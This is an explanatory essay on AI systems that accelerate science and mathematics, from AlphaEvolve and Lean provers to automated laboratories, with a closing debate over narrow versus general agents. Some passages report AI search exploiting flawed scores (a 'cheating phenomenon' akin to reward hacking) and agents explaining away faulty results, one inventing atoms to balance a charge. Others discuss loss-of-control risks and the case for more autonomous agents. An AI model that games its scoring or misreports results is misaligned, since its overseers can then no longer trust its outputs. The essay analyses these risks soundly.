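Each L(A) is a weighted sum of A's entries, and each R(B) is a weighted sum of B's entries. Each P is a fixed 4×4 grid of numbers that determines how much of the product L(A)R(B) goes into each entry of the answer. The formula has 2,304 coefficients. Even for 3×3 matrices, there are more possible methods than atoms in the universe, as a DeepMind researcher explains in Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*.

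Checking a method is easy by comparison. A program multiplies out the formula and compares it with the definition of matrix multiplication, which sets 4,096 conditions, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer. If the coefficients meet all of them exactly, the method works for every pair of matrices. AlphaEvolve found the coefficients indirectly, by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for them by gradual adjustment, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

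The practical value is smaller than the publicity suggested. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Since a complex multiplication takes three real ones, the 48 multiplications could require as many as 144 real multiplications. Researchers soon removed this drawback in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a version with 204 other operations, such as additions, but does not claim that it runs faster.

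Strassen's original method, applied twice, takes 198 additions and subtractions. For a single pair of 4×4 matrices, the new version saves one multiplication but adds six other operations, which isn't a worthwhile trade on a modern processor. The saving matters more when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes far more computation than adding them. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a program could apply the new method at six successive levels and need about 12% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

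Nobody has found a general method with 47 multiplications. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that could search only for matrix methods, found one that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Davis reports that DeepMind could not extend AlphaTensor to other problems, so AlphaEvolve's greater breadth is an advance even if its most famous result saves little time.

### A wider test in mathematics

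Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, and beating the published record on one simple problem cost a few dollars in language-model fees. The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

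Expert users got much better results. In one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction until the researchers mentioned in the prompt that a better one was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually matched the known result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. A few hours may be enough for a well-defined problem in mathematics, but a scientist with a vaguer goal first has to decide how to measure success. InfoQ (2026) quotes a programmer who raises the same problem for ordinary business software, which often has no clear measure of success.

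### Proofs in Lean

Computers have proved theorems since researchers built the Logic Theorist in the 1950s, as King recounts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language for stating and proving mathematical claims. It starts with the statement to be proved as its goal. Each step either settles a goal or replaces it with others that should be easier. For example, if the goal is to prove a claim for every whole number from 0 upwards, one step might replace it with the goals of proving the claim for 0 and proving that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

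In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests steps and estimates how close each partial proof is to completion. A search algorithm explores the most promising lines, much as AlphaZero explores moves in chess, and the proof assistant Lean rejects invalid steps. Once nothing is left to prove, a small program at the core of Lean checks the whole proof. AlphaProof learned by attempting millions of problems and training on its successes. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. General-purpose models have since done better.

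If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, however unreliable the system that wrote the proof. But the statement may not mean what its author intended. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version carelessly stated for all natural numbers would be false, and a prover could refute it in one line with 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

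A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. For example, a theorem about every number that is both greater than 1 and less than 1 is trivially true, whatever it concludes, because no such number exists. Lean would correctly accept the proof. People therefore still have to read the statement, though this usually takes much less time than reading the proof. Checking the statement is harder outside pure mathematics, because it must also describe a real program or machine accurately.

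Georgiev and colleagues combined three systems on one problem. AlphaEvolve found a new way to construct small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, a version of Gemini, derived a formula for their size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof was able to translate the three-dimensional proof into Lean because it was long but fairly elementary. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

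*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The agents made some operations up to 290 times more efficient and used the proof assistant Lean to prove the algorithms correct, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). Scientists will still need a quantum computer powerful enough to run the algorithms.

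### Software for science

Many scientific problems have no proof but do have a score, such as how closely a forecast matches later events. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) writes software for these problems. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a loop similar to AlphaEvolve's. ERA keeps every program it has tried, and its next candidate is a modified version of the program with the highest value of

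rank + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + v)

Programs with better scores have a higher rank, and n is the number of programs so far. ERA counts a visit to a program when it creates that program or any of its descendants. The program's visit count is v, the total across all programs is N, and the constant c sets how much ERA explores. The second term shrinks as v rises, so ERA eventually leaves a program whose descendants have stopped improving and returns to one it has visited less. Users can also add ideas from published papers to the prompt.

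In one test, ERA had to write software that removed differences caused by laboratories' equipment and procedures from measurements of individual cells, while preserving biological differences. It produced 87 programs, of which 40 outscored every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method, partly because it combined two existing methods, an idea that first appeared on attempt 429.

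In another test, ERA forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States during the 2024–25 season. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the work of dozens of expert teams. This was a retrospective test, so ERA may have had more complete data than the teams had at the time. The researchers also report that 14 models beat the official forecast, but they compared those models on only three forecast dates.

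ERA can reduce the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days, according to Aygün and colleagues. They predict that progress will soon speed up significantly in fields where machines can score solutions. This is plausible for work that consists of writing and comparing software. How much a whole field speeds up also depends on the rest of its work, as in Jones's model. Health officials can use a better COVID forecast immediately, but biologists with better-organised cell data still need experiments to find out what the cells do. Aygün and colleagues distinguish better predictive software from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about causes and theories.

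### When the score is wrong

A search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find any gap between the score and the real goal. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, if a solution has to be a function that is never negative, but the checker tests it only at separate points, the search may find a function that scores well because it drops below zero between those points. This requires no intention to deceive, because the search simply keeps whatever scores best. Exact checks prevent such errors. For example, Epoch AI accepts only whole numbers and exact fractions in proposed matrix methods, because computers round decimals.

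When programs are scored on data, the search can also pick ones that scored well by chance. If 1,000 programs are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Aygün and colleagues guarded against this by developing the cell programs on one set of data and reporting their scores on another set of about 1.7 million cells. This does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. A program could erase a biological difference that all 13 of the leaderboard's measures miss and still score well on both sets.

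The harm from a flawed score depends on how people use the result. A false record in geometry wastes some mathematicians' time, while an error in a chip can ruin an expensive production run. When AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's chips, engineers therefore required a separate check that the circuit still worked correctly.

### Faster computing for AI

Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve the computing that trains and runs its AI models, including Gemini. Google DeepMind reports that a better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. The simpler circuit was for a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular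 tool in TPU design. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months.

These are Google's own figures. Davis found them impressive but noted that Google had not published enough detail for him to evaluate them. The two training figures also illustrate a bottleneck. If making a calculation 23% faster saves 1% of the total time, that calculation originally took only about 5% of the time, so even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5%. Gains can be larger where engineers have done less optimization. The payments company Klarna, for example, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models.

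### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, another Google system, arranges the large components of a chip, which are mostly blocks of memory. A good layout keeps the wires between components short and avoids crowding them. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues treated this task as a game in which a neural network places one component at a time and receives a final score based on estimates of wire length, crowding and density. The researchers reported that the network produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has since used AlphaChip for several generations of TPU.

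Other researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the method as closely as they could. They found that a commercial program and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better, and that AlphaChip's quick score poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had left out the training on earlier chips that the method depends on, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* examined Google's paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum in 2024.

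AlphaChip probably works, since Google would be unlikely to keep using it if its layouts were bad. But its effect on AI progress depends on whether it works better than the alternatives, which Google's continued use doesn't show. Outsiders cannot fully repeat Google's experiment because the company has not released the TPU designs it used for training. A trial on public chip designs, with full training and the same amount of computing for every method, would be far more convincing than further argument.

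### Whether the gains compound

Separate savings multiply, so fifty changes that each cut training time by 1% would together make training about 1.65 times as fast. But engineers tend to find the easiest savings first, no calculation can be made infinitely fast, and a new chip may make an old improvement useless. Gains compound in a stronger sense only if each one helps to produce the next.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up research enough to produce a further gain of r%, which produces another of r²%, and so on. If r is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − r)%, so an r of 0.5 turns the original 1% into 2%. The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1. There seems to be no public measurement of r for AlphaEvolve, but it is probably well below 1 for savings in training time. Cutting Gemini's training time by 1% doesn't make Gemini 1% better at finding the next saving, and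 engineers still have to choose problems, write scoring functions and test the results.

Better language models offer a more direct route. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger models. Aygün and colleagues tested ERA with several models and found a less consistent benefit. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the error score for flu forecasting from 93 to 73, but raised the score for combining cell data only from 0.655 to 0.664, which is within the usual variation between runs. ERA's searches also stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

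This evidence fits a series of modest savings better than runaway growth. The biggest exception would be a new training method that let models learn far more from the same amount of computing. AlphaEvolve could search for one, since its scoring function can train a model and measure the result. But each candidate would need its own training run, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. General-purpose agents that can also choose research questions may have a larger effect on AI development.

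### The risks of provers and of systems that improve computing

Algorithms found by AI search are usually harmless in themselves. A rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre can't be used to injure people, but it gives a company more computing for its next model, whether or not safety research has kept up. The main risk of systems that improve computing is therefore that they speed up AI development. The savings reported so far suggest that this risk is moderate, but it would become serious if a search greatly reduced the cost of training. Google DeepMind also lists safety measures for advanced AI models among AlphaEvolve's uses, but doesn't say how much it helped.

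A prover for pure mathematics carries less risk of speeding up AI development, because a theorem about prime numbers does not make chips faster. Some risk remains because developers train general-purpose models on mathematical problems whose answers a machine can check, and a prover can supply more of these problems.

Misuse risk is also low for provers. For algorithm searchers, it depends on what the score rewards, because a user could reward programs for breaking into computers, much as Urbina and colleagues rewarded a drug-design program for toxicity. Aygün and colleagues warn that ERA reduces the expertise people need to build advanced models in dangerous fields. Google can monitor AlphaEvolve's users because it provides the system as a cloud service. The service became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google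 can't monitor the users of open alternatives such as *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems.

The risk of error is very low for provers if somebody reads the formal statement carefully. It is higher for systems that improve computing, where a program may pass every test and still fail on a rare input that nobody tested. Proof can remove some of these errors, but only if engineers can state exactly what the program should do.

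Loss-of-control risk is low for both. Davis objects to calling AlphaEvolve an agent and compares it to a desk calculator, which is reasonable as long as it can only submit programs for scoring. But a general-purpose model wrote those programs and no human has read them, so operators should run them on isolated machines without access to the internet or the scoring function.

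## Systems that run experiments and equipment

Jones's model implies that experiments and other physical tasks will increasingly limit progress as the cost of thinking falls. Some AI systems now work on these tasks directly, either by controlling a machine from moment to moment or by choosing a series of experiments for robots to carry out.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Physicists hope to use tokamaks to produce energy from nuclear fusion. The plasma is unstable, so a control system must constantly correct its position and shape, and engineers normally have to do a lot of work to prepare that system for each new shape.

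Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, used a single neural network to control the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. The network took in 90 observations of the plasma, according to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022), and set the voltages of all 19 magnetic coils, thousands of times a second. It learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it tried out commands. A training program scored how close the plasma came to its target and adjusted the network's weights to make successful commands more likely. The researchers then ran the trained network on the real machine, where it produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. According to Degrave and colleagues, this was the first use of reinforcement learning for feedback control on a tokamak.

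The early controllers were less accurate than the researchers wanted and took a long time to learn each new task. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and at least a threefold cut in training time for new tasks. Experiments on the TCV tokamak supported the simulated results. By October 2026, researchers had demonstrated learned magnetic control for five tokamaks, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026).

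Adishchev and colleagues, who work for the company Next Step Fusion, trained a controller for a harder task, starting up a plasma. The plasma begins small, leaning against the inner wall, and the controller has to enlarge it, raise its current and detach it from the wall. Every millisecond, the training program gives each quantity, such as current or density, a score of

r = 1 / (1 + (d/γ)²)

where d is the distance from the target and γ is the distance that earns half marks. It then combines the scores so that the worst counts most. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, combine to about 0.55, although their average is 0.7. This discourages the controller from neglecting one quantity to perfect another. It doesn't solve every problem with the score, because a controller could earn a comfortable total by leaving the plasma safely against the wall. The developers therefore added a bonus for detaching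 it.

In 1,024 simulated start-ups, the controller formed the target shape in 86% of cases and held it to the end, at 1.2 seconds, in 58%. It held only 28% of the plasmas with the highest target currents, some of which may be physically impossible without extra heating. The immediate use is in planning experiments. Engineers now propose a start-up, retune a controller, simulate it and try again. A controller that can follow many different targets removes the retuning.

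None of these studies measures how much sooner a fusion experiment finishes. Routine use has also come slowly. Four years after the first demonstration, *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping of plasmas in TCV by a related method, but lists routine operation as future work. Better control lets physicists try more plasma shapes, but a power station also needs materials that survive years of neutron bombardment.

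### How an automated laboratory chooses its next experiment

An automated, or self-driving, laboratory works more slowly than a plasma controller because each step is a whole experiment. Many of these laboratories choose the next experiment using Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for finding the best conditions in few trials.

In an invented example, a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction. Trials at 60, 80 and 100 °C gave yields of 40%, 60% and 50%. A statistical model fits many possible curves to these results. It then calculates an expected yield and an uncertainty for each untried temperature, with larger uncertainties far from the temperatures already tried. One common rule scores each temperature by its expected yield plus twice its uncertainty.

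| Temperature | Expected yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 54 | 4 | 62 |
| 90 °C | 59 | 4 | 67 |
| 120 °C | 42 | 14 | 70 |

The laboratory tests 120 °C next, even though the predicted yield is higher at 90 °C, because predictions for high temperatures are so uncertain that the best yield could be there. If the yield is only 20%, the score for 120 °C drops sharply and the laboratory tests 90 °C next. A rule that gave uncertainty less weight would have chosen 90 °C first, but might have missed a better temperature range.

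The choice of experiment matters far more when there are many variables. A chemist with only a temperature to set could try every option, but ten ingredients at five possible concentrations each give nearly ten million recipes. The method searches only the ingredients and ranges that people give it, however, and it can find the best recipe without explaining why that recipe works. Adam, the yeast-research robot that King and his colleagues built before Eve, was instead designed to select experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses about the yeast's genes.

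A good rule for choosing experiments reduces the number needed, and robots increase the number run each week. The two gains multiply, so if the rule needs a third as many experiments and the robots run four times as many each week, the search takes a twelfth of the time. Measuring the speed-up fairly therefore requires a comparison with people or a simpler rule working toward the same goal, and few of the best-known results include one.

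### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic compounds, mostly powders. Its software proposes a recipe based on published ones, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. An instrument then shines X-rays through the product and records a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Another program compares this pattern with the one expected for the target compound to check whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the laboratory tries another recipe. In November 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions, including some by the Google DeepMind team that developed GNoME.

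*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials was new, because the lab had misidentified most of its products and the rest were already known. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software's analysis of the X-ray patterns was at a "completely novice human level".

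The most common problem was disorder. A prediction might put iron and chromium atoms in fixed, alternating positions in a crystal. In a real sample, the two metals may share those positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered compound for decades. The two versions can give almost the same X-ray pattern because X-rays interact with an atom's electrons, and iron and chromium have similar numbers of them. Leeman and colleagues estimated that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) supports this estimate by identifying known disordered versions of 22 of 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making.

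Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team later published a correction, which *MatOS* (2026) dates to 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets.

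The correction keeps the claim that robots can make predicted compounds quickly and with little help, at about two a day, but drops the claim that matters most for progress, that the laboratory had discovered dozens of materials. The dispute also revealed a weakness in the A-Lab's design. The lab relied on its own software to judge whether it had succeeded, so when the software misread a pattern, the lab recorded a discovery and moved on. Sending a sample of the products to independent chemists before publication would have taken little effort compared with two years of argument.

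### A language model in charge

The A-Lab and most laboratories that use Bayesian optimization are narrow systems. In others, a general-purpose language model now directs the work. ChemAgents, the Llama-based robotic chemist, used data from 100 automated experiments to find a five-metal catalyst, according to Jedlička. CRESt, another laboratory that *MatOS* describes, combines the two approaches. It selects catalyst recipes by Bayesian optimization informed by published knowledge, and uses a model that processes images and text to diagnose failed experiments.

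The largest documented example is a 2026 project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5's task was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, in which the contents of broken-open bacteria produce the protein in a liquid mixture. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each recipe, and a program rejected any plate that the robots could not make. The robots mixed and incubated the rest and returned the yields, which GPT-5 used to design the next plates. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes.

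The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and its yield was 27% higher. The baseline came from another group's paper, not a side-by-side test. Ginkgo and OpenAI both sell the technology they were testing, but they reported enough detail for readers to examine where the gain came from.

The mixture's cost per litre (cost per gram times yield) fell by about 23%, from $1,676 to $1,283. That fall and the higher yield each account for about half of the drop in cost per gram. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the published recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both, so much of the saving per litre probably came from the procedure rather than GPT-5's choices. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that produced more protein from less extract.

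The largest jump in performance came in the fourth of six rounds. By then, staff had improved the DNA and the extract, and had given GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the rival group's paper. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Smith and colleagues also did not report giving a Bayesian optimizer the same robots and the same 36,000 attempts. That would have been the most useful comparison for choosing between narrow and general systems.

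GPT-5 did do some things an ordinary optimizer can't. It suggested more than 20 ingredients that were not on its list, and several ended up in the best recipes. Some of its suggestions also appear in the rival paper, though it made them before it had access to that paper. In its notes, it also criticised the large differences between copies of the same recipe, which a narrow optimizer would have treated as noise. Staff responded by changing the stock solutions so that the robots could measure them more accurately.

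But people still did much of the work, writing the robots' procedures, buying and preparing ingredients, and loading the machines. The robots gained speed by running many plates at once, not by shortening the incubation, which usually took 20 hours. Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, account for most of such a laboratory's costs. Choosing experiments well therefore becomes more valuable as automation spreads, because each wasted plate still costs money. The gain may also be specific to one protein. When the researchers used one of their best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six had yields high enough to see in a standard test.

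### Accidents and errors

Mistakes are more dangerous when an AI controls a robot than when it only makes predictions, as AlphaFold does, because a wrong command can break an instrument or start a fire. King makes this point about language models in particular, since they sometimes produce fluent but false statements. Two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the main rounds had serious flaws. One design overfilled the wells, and the other put only sugars in every well because GPT-5 converted units incorrectly. These errors did no harm because the ingredients were harmless, but the same mistake in units could injure somebody in a laboratory that handles explosive or toxic chemicals.

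Simple limits prevent many such accidents. The Ginkgo system checked each design against permitted ingredients and volumes, and staff added a new check after the overfilled plate. Adishchev and colleagues used a conventional controller for one especially delicate part of plasma control, keeping the plasma from drifting up or down. Limits like these should work independently of the AI, because nobody can review a command every millisecond. A narrow optimizer needs them too, because a score that rewards only yield won't stop it from raising the temperature to an unsafe level.

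Errors of interpretation can be harder to catch than physical ones, as the A-Lab showed. General-purpose agents may notice more warning signs, but they can explain them away. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that searched a database containing faulty entries. At least ten agents recorded that their best material looked strange, and each took this as a reason for its excellent performance. One calculated that the structure had an impossible electric charge, then balanced the charge with atoms that were not in the file. A laboratory that tried to make this material would eventually discover the error, but only after spending money on the attempt.

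### Misuse, remote orders and control

Automated laboratories could weaken the main protection against misuse of biological design tools, which is that an attacker still needs skill, equipment and repeated testing. OpenAI describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software. Its customers don't need to know how to handle a pipette and may never meet the staff. A language model could also turn a vague request into a workable procedure, so the two together are more worrying than either alone.

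The danger depends heavily on what the laboratory contains. An attacker could do a great deal with a laboratory equipped to grow viruses, but little with robots that can only mix harmless ingredients for a fluorescent protein. Plasma controllers carry almost no misuse risk, since very few people have a tokamak. Misuse of a cloud laboratory is easier to control than misuse of a design model that anyone can download, because the laboratory's operator can check customers, inspect each order and refuse harmful ones. The operator may not recognise a harmful project if a customer splits it among several companies, so laboratories would need to share information about suspicious orders. Governments may also have to require customer and order checks, because otherwise the least careful company could attract the customers that others refuse, as with DNA synthesis.

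The risk of losing control of a narrow optimizer is very low, even though it acts in the physical world. It can select a temperature from a list, but it cannot order equipment, copy itself or switch to studying something else. A general-purpose agent with internet access and authority to buy materials could do much more, and its operators would have more trouble predicting what it might do. Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 internet access but did not let it write the robots' procedures. That kept a general model in a fairly narrow role, but Ginkgo could lift the restriction by changing the software.

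Most of these systems are unlikely to speed up AI, because better catalysts and plasmas do not improve AI models. Their data may carry more of this risk than their products, because a developer could use experimental results to train general models to design better experiments, much as checkable proofs help to train models in mathematics. Smith and colleagues collected almost 150,000 measurements, which they consider enough to support reinforcement learning.

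## Whether general systems speed research more than narrow ones

Nobody knows whether a narrow optimizer with Ginkgo's robots and 36,000 attempts would have matched GPT-5. Researchers in any field have seldom compared narrow and general systems on the same work, so people have mostly argued from theory about which speeds up research more. A narrow system may do one task superbly, while a general one does many tasks fairly well. In Jones's model, both strengths help, but very large speed-ups require machines to take over most of the tasks people now do.

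### Why specialists might win

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that developers should build the best specialists they can and combine them where necessary. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They expect that an AI system that also had to fold laundry would be worse at this than one that worked only on proteins.

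Goldfeder and colleagues base this partly on the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, which is roughly that no method of learning or searching beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit row of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. If all eight possible rows are equally likely, the third digit is 0 half the time, whatever the first two are, so no program can do better than guessing. A program can do better only if it relies on a true assumption about the rows, for example that digits tend to repeat. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system succeeds by fitting its problem closely.

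The theorem supports their case less than it seems to, because scientists don't face a random sample of all possible problems. Chemistry, geology and medicine all use arithmetic, statistics, computer code and written language. A system that learns these once can use them in every field.

Their argument about limited resources is better. Computing power that a developer uses for one task is not available for another. Training on several tasks can also make a network worse at each, an effect called negative transfer, if the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send each input to only part of the network, so even a seemingly general model relies on specialised parts. But the argument depends on the specialist and the generalist having similar budgets. The developer of a general model can spread its costs over millions of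 customers, so it can afford far more computing power than most scientific laboratories.

Developers of AI have also learned to distrust expert knowledge. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described the "bitter lesson" that methods that make good use of more computing tend to beat methods that build in what experts know. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but reply that a system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins, even if its developers need to know less and less about them.

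A large enough collection of specialists might cover all of research. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing set of services, each performing a task for its users. In AI research, for example, one service might prepare data, another design a network and another test it, while people set the goals. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler wrote this just before language models became widely useful. Developers now use models to train other models, much as he expected, but one model also provides many services he had expected to be separate, such as translation and programming.

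Aguirre argues more modestly, in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that human experts with powerful tools can get almost everything people want from AI. He points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, who need better tools more than they need replacements. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks people who wait can still have the benefits later, whereas they might not recover from a disaster. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly thinks safe general AI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

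Cancer, for example, kills about ten million people a year, so a ten-year delay to treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths would lead to about ten million more deaths. Whether a delay is justified depends on its length and how much risk it avoids, and Aguirre doesn't estimate the length. His argument and Tegmark's also cover general-purpose tools, so they don't show that narrow systems would be enough.

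### Why generalists might win

Researchers spend much of their time on work that no specialist model does, such as reading, choosing questions, writing code and interpreting odd results. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) distinguishes AI that solves a problem people have defined, such as AlphaFold, from a general-purpose assistant that is given an open problem and works out how to solve it. Jeannot considers language models well suited to the second role because they have learned from every discipline and can explore many hypotheses at once. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission similarly aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by putting AI agents at the centre of research.

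Jeannot also says AI systems are free from the confirmation bias that leads whole fields to miss promising directions. This is doubtful, because the agents that searched a faulty materials database noticed that their best results looked strange and then explained this away.

Another argument for general systems comes from an older debate about tools and agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that developers could avoid the dangers of an agent by building AI as a tool, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* recounts. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would also drive it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent.

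In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents even if the tools are safer. If a human takes up half the time of every decision, no improvement in the AI can make decisions more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, the human may also do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program and chose among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake.

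Agents may also learn better, because they can choose what to observe. For example, a clinical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

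Much of this argument supports giving systems freedom to act more than making them general. A Bayesian optimizer is narrow, but one that chooses its own next experiment gains the advantage Gwern describes. How much human involvement slows a system also depends on how long each step takes. An hour's wait for approval would cripple a program that trades shares in microseconds, but it lengthens a month-long cell experiment by about 0.1%. Agents therefore have a large advantage in programming and mathematics, and a much smaller one in laboratories where most of the time is spent waiting for results.

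Commercial pressure will probably produce more agents anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are making their models act more independently because customers want it.

### Whether specialists can work together

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that a collection of services could compete with a unified agent. He argues that it is hard to combine weak services into a competitive system and to make strong services safe. He agrees with Drexler that services will probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before any single system can do nearly all of it.

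Ngo gives his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep Drexler's overall view in mind, often revise his impression of it, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. It is unclear how one service could understand the idea and another write about it. Many services would also need the same basic abilities, so it might be more efficient to put those abilities in one system. Coordinating the services also takes a broad understanding of the world, so if an AI does it, the collection includes a general system.

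His objection is strong when the result of one task is hard to pass on to the next, and weaker when the result is exact. Georgiev and colleagues, in their work on sets of points, could pass a construction from AlphaEvolve to Deep Think and a proof from Deep Think to AlphaProof, because a construction or a proof contains everything the next system needs. A biologist's suspicion that a sample is contaminated is much harder to put into a fixed format. Today's specialist systems therefore usually depend on people, or on a language model, to connect them.

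Some people argue that general systems are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favours faster AI development because he expects it to bring better medicine, greater prosperity and more varied products to people alive today. A stronger version of this view is that AlphaFold will do much less for health than agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because medicine relies on factories and suppliers as well as discoveries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, which also required other industries, including plants that could liquefy helium on a large scale. If agents are useful because they can do almost any job, removing the danger would also remove much of the benefit.

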